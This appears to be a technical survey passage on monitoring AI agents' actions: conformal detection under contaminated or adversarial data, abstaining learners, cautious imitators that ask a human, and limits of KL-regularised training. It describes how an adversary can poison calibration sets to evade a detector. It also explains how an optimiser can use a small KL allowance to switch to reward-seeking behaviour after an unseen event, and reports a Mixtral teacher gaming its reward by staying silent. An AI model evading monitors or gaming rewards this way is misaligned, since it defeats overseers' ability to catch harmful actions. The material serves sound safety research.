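
Reference data often contain mistakes even when nobody is attacking. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, analyse a calibration set with $n_0$ genuine examples and $n_1$ outliers that somebody has wrongly included. They prove that

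$$P(\text{false alarm}) \le \alpha - \frac{n_1}{n_0+1}\,\big(1-\alpha-\bar F\big),$$

where $\bar F$ is the expected share of those outliers that score no higher than the alarm threshold. If the outliers tend to score higher than genuine examples, as they should with a decent score, $\bar F$ is below $1-\alpha$. The test then raises fewer false alarms than the shop allowed, but it also misses more novelties.

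Suppose the shop has 950 genuine tickets and 50 fraudulent ones in its calibration set, and that every fraud scores higher than every genuine ticket. At $\alpha = 2\%$, the test would catch every new fraud of this kind if the calibration set were clean. With the contaminated set, the test flags a new fraud only if it ranks in the top 20 of 51 frauds (itself and the 50 in the calibration set), so it catches 39% of them. The false-alarm rate falls from 2% to zero.

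Adversarial contamination can break the false-alarm bound. If the planted tickets all score very low, $\bar F$ is 1 and the limit rises to

$$\alpha\,\frac{n_0+n_1+1}{n_0+1}.$$

With 50 planted tickets, the limit on the false-alarm rate is only 2.1%. The ranking argument gives the same limit even if the person planting tickets has already seen all the genuine ones, as long as the score is fixed. A clerk's new refund triggers an alarm only if few calibration scores are above its own, which means few genuine scores are above it, whatever else is in the set. To double the false-alarm rate by adding tickets, a dishonest clerk would have to plant about as many as there are genuine ones. Deleting tickets is more effective, since removing the 19 oddest of 950 genuine tickets raises the rate from 2.0% to 3.9%.

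A fraudster would probably rather cause misses than false alarms, and misses are easier to cause. If a clerk adds 20 tickets with extremely high scores to the 950 genuine ones, no action that scores below all 20 can trigger an alarm at the 2% level. This makes the test conservative in the statistical sense and nearly useless as a detector.

Bashari and colleagues' remedy is to have a person check the calibration examples with the highest scores and remove only confirmed outliers. They tried this with 50 checks on six image datasets, with a target false-alarm rate of 1%. The table shows average results, with gains in detection measured relative to using the contaminated set as it is.

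| Share of outliers in the reference data | False-alarm rate with no cleaning | Gain from a perfectly clean set | Gain from 50 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 17% | 17% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 55% | 52% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 96% | 79% |

Deleting the highest scores without checking them also removed genuine but unusual examples. With 5% contamination, this raised the false-alarm rate to 3.6%. Checking 50 randomly chosen examples and using only the genuine ones did not work either, because 50 or fewer examples cannot produce a p-value as low as 1%.

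An experienced clerk at the shop could review the 50 oddest tickets in an afternoon and would probably notice 20 absurd ones. The clerk is less likely to find planted tickets that look ordinary. Such tickets do little harm in the calibration set, but in the training set they could make the score rate one particular fraud as normal.

### Robustness to small alterations

A defence against altered inputs needs some limit on what the attacker can change. *Robust* conformal methods assume that each altered input lies within a known distance $\varepsilon$ of the original. Many also need a limit on how fast the score can change. Suppose that moving an input by up to $\varepsilon$ changes its score by at most $L\varepsilon$, and let $q$ be the ordinary threshold. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) describes the usual argument. A genuine example passes the ordinary test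 with probability at least $1-\alpha$, and whenever it passes at $q$, every permitted alteration of it passes at $q + L\varepsilon$. Raising the threshold by $L\varepsilon$ therefore preserves the false-alarm guarantee under the worst permitted alteration.

Raising the threshold makes fraud easier to miss. If $q = 4$ and $L\varepsilon = 1$, the robust threshold is 5. A fraudster can lower a score by up to 1, so the test is certain to catch a fraud only if it originally scored above 6. A shop that has calibrated on harmful refunds to limit its miss rate would instead lower the threshold by $L\varepsilon$ and accept more false alarms.

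In classification, leaving the right label out of the set corresponds to a false alarm, and robustness requires larger sets. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (Massena, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) uses neural networks whose outputs cannot change quickly as the input changes. The target was 90% coverage under alterations of size 0.02 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The sets contained 111 labels on average and included the right one 97.4% of the time. An earlier method returned all 1,000 labels for every image, which is robust but uninformative. The new method needs a network with a known limit on its sensitivity, which attention-based networks, including most language models, generally lack.

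Massena and colleagues also found a mistake, similar to overfitting, in two earlier guarantees about how far ordinary conformal coverage can fall under attack. They avoid it by measuring the worst-case coverage on data not used to set the threshold.

*Randomised smoothing* works with almost any model. It runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and combines the results. The noisy copies of two nearby inputs overlap heavily, so their combined results can't differ much. However, smoothing takes a lot of computation. In ImageNet tests reported in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026), it needed 1,950 runs of the model per image to check whether a small alteration could change the prediction, and it certified 70% of images as safe. The paper's proposed replacement needs only one run per image and certified 56%.

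The replacement for smoothing needs less computation but gives a weaker guarantee. Smoothing certifies each image separately, with high confidence. The replacement limits only the average share of inputs that it approves even though an alteration has changed the prediction. With this limit set at 5%, the measured share was 2.3%. The attacker may know the model and the original input, but not the random noise used in the check.

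Li avoids limits on distance by scoring only features that the attacker can't influence. In 180 attempts by attackers who could query the model's score, none of these features changed, so the attacks had no effect on coverage. Accuracy on untampered traffic was 7 to 14 percentage points lower than with all the features. Li also had to remove features calculated from those the attacker controls, because leaving them in lowered coverage by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. The refund shop could similarly rely on delivery records and ignore the wording of complaints, though some honest complaints would then be hard to judge.

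Many attacks on language models are poorly described as small changes to an input. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) examined models under pressure from peers who unanimously gave a wrong answer. Coverage fell below its 90% target to between 61% and 74% for three of the four models, even with a separate threshold for each. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction*, Bao, Dang and colleagues (2025) criticise robust methods more generally for either producing large sets or failing against other types and sizes of attack. None of these methods solves the problem of the optimiser either, because it may select a refund that is far from anything a clerk would do.

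### Abstaining on arbitrary examples

Goldwasser and colleagues let the adversary replace any number of test examples with anything, but they also let the learner abstain. The learner has $n$ labelled training examples and must classify $n$ new, unlabelled ones, which it sees all at once. It proceeds as follows.

1. Fit a rule $h$ to the training examples.
2. Look for another rule that agrees with $h$ on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the new batch.
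3. If such a rule exists, abstain wherever the two rules disagree, and repeat step 2 on the remaining examples. Otherwise, use $h$ on whatever is left.

The guarantee requires the true rule to belong to the class of rules that the learner searches. The true rule agrees with $h$ on the training examples, since $h$ fits them perfectly. If $h$ were wrong on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the batch, the true rule would have kept the learner from stopping. This holds for every possible batch, including one from an adversary who knows the training data, $h$ and the algorithm. The learner never abstains on a training example, so it rarely abstains on new examples from the same source.

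Seeing the whole batch also helps against repeated attacks. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed refunds are near-copies of one fraud, and each looks like an ordinary ticket. With $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the learner abstains on them if some rule in the class rejects all 100 and still accepts every genuine training ticket. If there were only 30 copies, it might approve them, since they would make up only 3% of the batch.

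If the class has VC dimension $d$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ both the error rate on the batch and the rate of abstention on genuine examples are at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2d}{n}\log_2 2n} + \frac{1}{n}\log_2\frac{1}{\delta}.$$

For $d = 10$ and 5,000 labelled tickets, this limit is 23% at 95% confidence. Reducing it to 5% takes about 145,000 labelled tickets and an equally large batch. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the square-root dependence on $d/n$ in general. Without an adversary, the error would shrink roughly in proportion to $d/n$.

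An agent that settles tickets one at a time can't wait for a batch. Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) consider a stream of genuine examples into which an adversary may insert any number of others, in *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*. The learner answers or abstains, then sees the correct answer. It is not penalized for abstaining on an inserted example.

Suppose a refund is acceptable if it is below some unknown amount, and the agent knows that £80 was acceptable and £120 was not. An adversary can ask about £100, then about an amount in the remaining gap, and so on, so an agent that must always answer can keep making mistakes forever. The agent can avoid these mistakes by abstaining inside the gap, and each example the adversary inserts only narrows the gap. On average, it then abstains on at most $2\ln T$ genuine tickets out of $T$, or about 28 when $T$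 is one million.

For more complicated rules, Goel and colleagues' learner measures how much the rules still consistent with past answers could disagree about fresh genuine examples. It abstains if neither possible answer would reduce this disagreement much. Otherwise it picks the answer that would leave more disagreement, so any mistake reduces the disagreement a lot. It makes at most $d^2 \ln T$ mistakes and $6d$ needless abstentions on average. For $d = 10$ and a million tickets, that is about 1,400 mistakes and 60 abstentions, however many examples the adversary inserts.

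To measure this uncertainty, the learner must know the distribution of genuine examples. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) removes this requirement, but its guarantees are weaker. If the adversary fixes its examples in advance, the paper's algorithm can keep both mistakes and needless abstentions to about the order of $T^{3/4}$, which is roughly 32,000 for a million examples, ignoring constants. Yu and Blanchard also show that for some simple classes, no algorithm can bring both below the order of $\sqrt{T}$. For adversaries that don't fix their examples in advance, such as an optimiser that learns from what passed, they give a guarantee for classes with extra structure, such as linear rules, and leave the general case open.

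| Defence | What the adversary may do | Assumption about scores or rules | Access to test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust conformal methods | Alter each input by a limited amount | The score, or a smoothed version of it, changes slowly | One input at a time |
| Li's restricted features | Alter certain features freely | The score uses only features out of the attacker's reach | One input at a time |
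| Goldwasser and colleagues | Replace any number of examples, knowing the training data and the algorithm | The true rule is fixed and belongs to a class of finite VC dimension | A whole batch, without labels |
| Goel and colleagues | Insert any number of examples, reacting to earlier answers | Same as for Goldwasser and colleagues | One example at a time, with the distribution of genuine examples known |
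| Yu and Blanchard | Insert any number of examples, fixed in advance unless the class has extra structure | Same as for Goldwasser and colleagues | One example at a time, with the correct answer afterwards |

The abstention guarantees cover actions that an optimiser selected because they passed the detector, since the test examples can be anything. The earlier impossibility theorems don't apply because the guarantees assume that the true rule belongs to a limited class. The training labels can all be the same, so the shop could in principle use Goldwasser and colleagues' method with approved refunds alone. But a rule for which refunds are acceptable has to take account of free text, order histories and company policy, which may require a large class. If the class needed a VC dimension of a million, a 5% limit would require about 29 billion labelled tickets.

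## An imitator that asks its demonstrator when unsure

Most of the methods so far check an action after the agent has proposed it. The refund shop could instead build caution into the imitator, so that it acts alone only as far as every plausible model of the clerks' behaviour allows, and otherwise asks a clerk. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes such an imitator. It needs no calibration set, and it doesn't assume that the data are exchangeable or that the agent can start again after a mistake. It does assume that a correct model of the demonstrator is among its candidates, much as the abstention methods assumed that the true rule belonged to a known class. It asks for help when its candidate models disagree, rather than when a calibrated interval is too wide, as ConformalDAgger did.

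### Taking the lowest plausible probability

The imitator works as follows.

1. Start with a finite or countable list of models of the demonstrator. Each model gives a probability to every action, given the whole history so far. Give each model a positive prior weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
2. Whenever the demonstrator acts, multiply each model's weight by the probability it gave to that action, then rescale. The imitator's own actions don't change the weights.
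3. Rank the models by weight. Keep a model if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. In this section $\alpha$ is a small number that the user chooses, not a false-alarm rate.
4. Take each action with the *lowest* probability that any of the kept models gives it.
5. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, $\theta$, ask the demonstrator to choose the action.

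Suppose the clerks settle every cracked phone case with a refund or a replacement, and the shop has two models with equal prior weights.

| | Refund | Replace | Ask a clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 10% | |
| Model B | 60% | 40% | |
| Imitator, keeping both models | 60% | 10% | 30% |

If model A is correct, the customer gets a replacement 13% of the time: 10% from the imitator and 3% from a clerk the imitator asks.

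Each refund a clerk chooses multiplies B's weight relative to A's by 0.6/0.9, or two thirds, and each replacement multiplies it by four. After one replacement and then nine refunds, B's share falls to 9.4%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the imitator drops B, copies A and stops asking about phone cases.

Six refunds in a row are also enough to eliminate B. If B is the correct model, the first six answers are all refunds 4.7% of the time. The imitator would then copy the wrong model, and because it no longer asks, it would get no more answers that could correct the mistake. With $\alpha = 0.001$, eliminating B takes 18 refunds in a row, which has a probability of only 0.01% under B. But if A is correct, the imitator then asks roughly 30 questions before dropping B, compared with about ten at $\alpha = 0.1$.

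The imitator asks because its models' predictions differ, not because the clerks are unpredictable. If both models gave refunds a probability of 50%, it would choose at random whether to give one and never ask.

### What follows if the true model is on the list

Let $w$ be the prior weight of the true model. Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator keeps this model forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. This follows from the betting argument behind conformal test martingales. When a model is true, the reciprocal of its weight doesn't grow on average. The reciprocal starts at $1/w$, and the imitator can drop the model only if it rises above $1/\alpha$. By Ville's inequality, the chance that it ever does is at most $\alpha/w$. In the example with $\alpha = 0.001$, this bound is 0.2%.

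As long as the imitator keeps the true model on its list, it never takes an action that the clerks have no chance of taking, because the lowest probability on the list for that action is then zero. This guarantee about the support applies even to complaints that nobody has seen before, because the list is such a strong assumption about the clerks.

The imitator also can't make a rare action much more common. It takes the action itself with at most the clerks' probability, and asking the clerks adds at most $\theta$ times that probability. In any given situation, the action is therefore at most $1+\theta$ times as likely as it would be with a clerk in charge, which is at most double. If the clerks' chance of paying the wrong account is never more than one in a million, whatever has happened before, the chance with the imitator is at most two in a million.

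An imitator could achieve all this by asking every time. The main theorem shows that it asks less and less often:

$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \theta_t^3\right] \le \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right),$$

where $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions. Because the sum is finite, $\theta_t$ must go to zero. The total number of questions can still be infinite. For example, a probability of $1/\sqrt{t}$ satisfies the theorem and leads to about 2,000 questions in the first million steps.

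Some bad outcomes, such as a customer gradually losing patience, depend on a long series of choices. The factors of $1+\theta$ can then compound, so a factor of 1.3 on each of 100 tickets becomes a factor of about 250 billion. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event is unlikely enough under the demonstrator, it is also unlikely under the imitator, but their bound on the imitator's probability falls very slowly as the demonstrator's does. In the two-model example with $\alpha = 0.001$ and 1,000 tickets, the bound is useful only if the event's probability under the clerks is below about one in $10^{214{,}000}$.

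This result also requires that an action's consequences not depend on whether the demonstrator or the imitator chose it. If customers complain more when they know software decided their refund, events may unfold differently even if the imitation is perfect.

### A travel agency with fussy clients

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator on a simulated travel agent who recommends restaurants to three clients. Each recommendation consists of four yes-or-no choices, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star. Each client wants a particular probability of "yes" for each choice, either 1/3, 2/3 or 1. With three clients and four choices each, there are $3^{12}$, or 531,441, possible models of the agent. A client quits if the recommendations become more than 100 times as likely under some other set of preferences as under the client's own.

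With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the imitator asked an average of 487 questions in 32,768 steps over 20 runs, and no client quit. Clients requested recommendations at only three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked the demonstrator for help with about 4% of the requests. After 1,000 steps of one run, the leading model assigned a 22% probability to one recommendation for the second client. Other models still on the list assigned it between 11% and 44%, so the imitator used the lowest value, 11%.

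This is much better than the theorem's guarantee. If all the models start with equal weight, the theorem guarantees only that the sum of cubes is below about $10^{50}$. But the test was easy, because the true model was on the list and the imitator had to learn only twelve numbers, each with three possible values.

### The cost of the guarantees

The imitator can fail badly if the true model isn't on the list. Suppose the clerks replace phone cases for customers who have already reported several damaged ones, but every model on the list ignores earlier claims. The models may come to agree with one another, and the imitator will then act without asking and be wrong. Cohen and colleagues say it is infeasible to include the true model in many real settings. They think a close approximation would plausibly be enough to keep bad events rare, but they don't prove it.

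In theory, the list could contain every computer program that predicts a demonstrator, with a prior weight that halves for each extra bit of program length. It would then include programs that predict clerks who change their habits on Mondays or after a new manager arrives. But the computation would be infeasible and the weights tiny. If the shortest accurate program for the clerks had 1,000 bits, $w$ would be about $10^{-301}$.

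The user also has to set $\alpha$ a few orders of magnitude below $w$ without knowing which model is true. If $\alpha$ stays at a fixed fraction of $w$, the bound on questions grows like $1/w^4$. Starting with recorded demonstrations can help by raising the true model's weight. That weight roughly doubles at each step if half the models confidently predict the wrong action each time, but it rises much more slowly if each wrong model differs from the true one at only a single step.

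Easier methods usually assume that the task can restart. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) studies repeated episodes with an expert who sometimes gives wrong answers. The learner asks the expert when its top-rated action is only slightly ahead of the others, compared with how much the models that still fit the expert's answers disagree. It needs no prior weights. The paper also shows that a learner with only recordings of such an expert can need exponentially more demonstrations as the task gets longer, and that asking questions avoids this.

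### Why a KL limit can fail in new situations

Companies often train a language model to imitate human text, then optimise it for a reward while limiting its KL divergence from the imitator. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that this limit can permit behaviour that no demonstrator would show.

An agent can have a small KL divergence from an imitator but a large one from the people it imitates. Suppose the clerks never refund £10,000, but the imitator does so with a probability of 0.1%. The imitator still predicts the clerks very well, but an agent that copies it exactly has a KL divergence of zero from the imitator and an infinite one from the clerks. An optimiser can also amplify the error. Making an action certain when the imitator gives it probability $q$ adds $\ln(1/q)$ *nats* (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) to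 the agent's divergence from the imitator. Always refunding £10,000 on one ticket would add 6.9 nats.

The main theorem is about an ideal Bayesian imitator that averages the predictions of all computable models instead of taking the lowest. The proof goes roughly as follows.

1. Choose an event that has never happened before, such as the first ticket of 2030.
2. For each model of the clerks, construct a second model that behaves identically until the event and then pursues the reward.
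3. The second program is longer by $\Delta$ bits. These describe the event, the reward and how much reward to aim for, and include some fixed overhead. Its prior weight is therefore at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the first.
4. The two models have made the same predictions up to the event, so the demonstrations cannot have changed the ratio of their weights.
5. When the event occurs, at least a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$ of the imitator's total weight predicts reward-seeking behaviour. An agent can therefore switch to that behaviour at a cost of at most $\Delta \ln 2$ nats.

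If the switch takes 30 extra bits to describe, it uses at most 21 nats of the agent's allowance, however many tickets the agent handles afterwards. The agent can keep its whole allowance for the event by copying the imitator until then.

More demonstrations don't remove the problem, because step 4 holds for any number of them. They only leave fewer simple events that have never happened. Cohen and colleagues prove that the description length of the simplest event that has not yet happened grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so the safe KL limit rises extremely slowly as data accumulate.

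They looked for a similar effect in the language model Mixtral-8x7B, which played a teacher whose reward depended on how positive a simulated student's replies sounded. The teacher was limited to a total of 10 or 20 nats over a conversation of 256 tokens (words or word fragments). It learned to say nothing, and the student's empty replies counted as neutral, earning half the maximum reward. With 20 nats, the teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more exchanges.

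Most of the divergence came in the first few replies, because once the teacher had been silent for a while, the original model also predicted silence. A limit of 10 nats lets an agent always do something that the original model gives a probability of at least one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would keep silent when a student said something like "I didn't want to bother you." When they doubled the length of the conversation without raising the limit, empty replies stayed as frequent with a limit of 10 nats and became more frequent with a limit of 20. They therefore recommend limiting the total divergence instead of the average per token.

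GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations and preferred the original model to the 10-nat teacher 85% of the time and to the 20-nat teacher 89% of the time. The experiment shows that an optimiser can push an imitator into simple, unwanted behaviour with only a small KL divergence from the original model. It doesn't test the argument about unprecedented events, and Mixtral is not an ideal Bayesian imitator.

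Cohen and colleagues propose using the cautious imitator as the reference instead. As long as it keeps the true model on its list, it never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator does. A policy therefore diverges from the cautious imitator at least as much as from the demonstrator, so limiting the first divergence also limits the second. They summarise the rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do." After an unprecedented event, the models on the list may disagree so much that no policy satisfies the limit, and the agent has to ask for help or stop. Nobody had found a practical way to approximate the cautious imitator for a large language model. Several trained copies of a model could stand in for the list, but they might all leave out the same possibility.

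One objection is that an agent also has to extrapolate a reward to new situations, so imitation isn't obviously the weaker guide. But people can often recognise a good result, such as a cured disease, even if they would never have taken the steps that led to it. A strict imitation limit would block those steps. Cohen and colleagues accept that their proposal could limit what a very capable agent achieves.

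### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Bayesian methods need a prior and a lot of computation. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, use distances instead. Their agent can ask a mentor what to do, but it never learns how dangerous its own actions were. They assume that if the agent copies the mentor's action from one situation into another at distance $r$, the chance of catastrophe differs by at most $Lr$ from what it would be if the mentor chose the action there.

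This assumption alone is not enough. Suppose situations are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. The range is divided into 10,000 equal sections, and each section has its own correct action out of two. A wrong action is harmless at the edge of a section and most dangerous in the middle. If the agent faces a million situations and asks 1,000 questions, it has to guess in at least 90% of the sections. With $L = 1$, a wrong guess has an average catastrophe risk of 1 in 40,000. The agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is roughly 1 in 77,000, while a mentor would certainly have avoided it. Plaut and colleagues prove that any agent whose rate of asking goes to zero can face a problem like this.

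The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy also belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, for example one with finite VC dimension when situations aren't too concentrated. It follows a weighted vote among candidate policies, which it updates by asking the mentor at random times. It also asks whenever the mentor has never recommended the chosen action in a sufficiently similar situation. The vote makes mistakes rare, and asking about unfamiliar actions limits how bad each mistake can be. As the time period grows, both the rate of asking and the *total* extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor go to zero.

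*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents whose actions change what happens next. In the long run, the agent earns nearly as much reward per step as the mentor, even without restarts and with infinitely many possible states. In $n$ dimensions, it asks on the order of $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$ questions over $T$ steps. Ignoring constants, a million steps would need about 32,000 questions in one dimension and 530,000 in ten.

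The method also requires the agent to measure distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector. A false-alarm guarantee alone doesn't give the agent such a detector.

In practice, an agent may not notice what has changed. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested agents in CoinRun, a video game where agents can learn a goal that matches the intended one only during training. Asking for help consistently improved results. But when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, the agent asked only after it had made mistakes. The internal state didn't seem to represent the coin, so a monitor using it could hardly detect that the coin had moved. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of test environments in which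 agents must decide when to hand control to an expert they never met in training.

*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) considers an agent that has nobody to ask and can either follow its existing policy or do nothing, which is always safe. The policy works well in familiar situations, but its losses can grow without limit as situations become less familiar. If every situation is very unfamiliar, the agent can't learn whether acting is safe without risking a disaster, and if it never acts, it may miss a benefit every time. If situations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, the agent can learn by acting only near familiar situations and stopping wherever the evidence shows harm. Its average loss compared with the best choices then goes to zero, although the time this takes grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.
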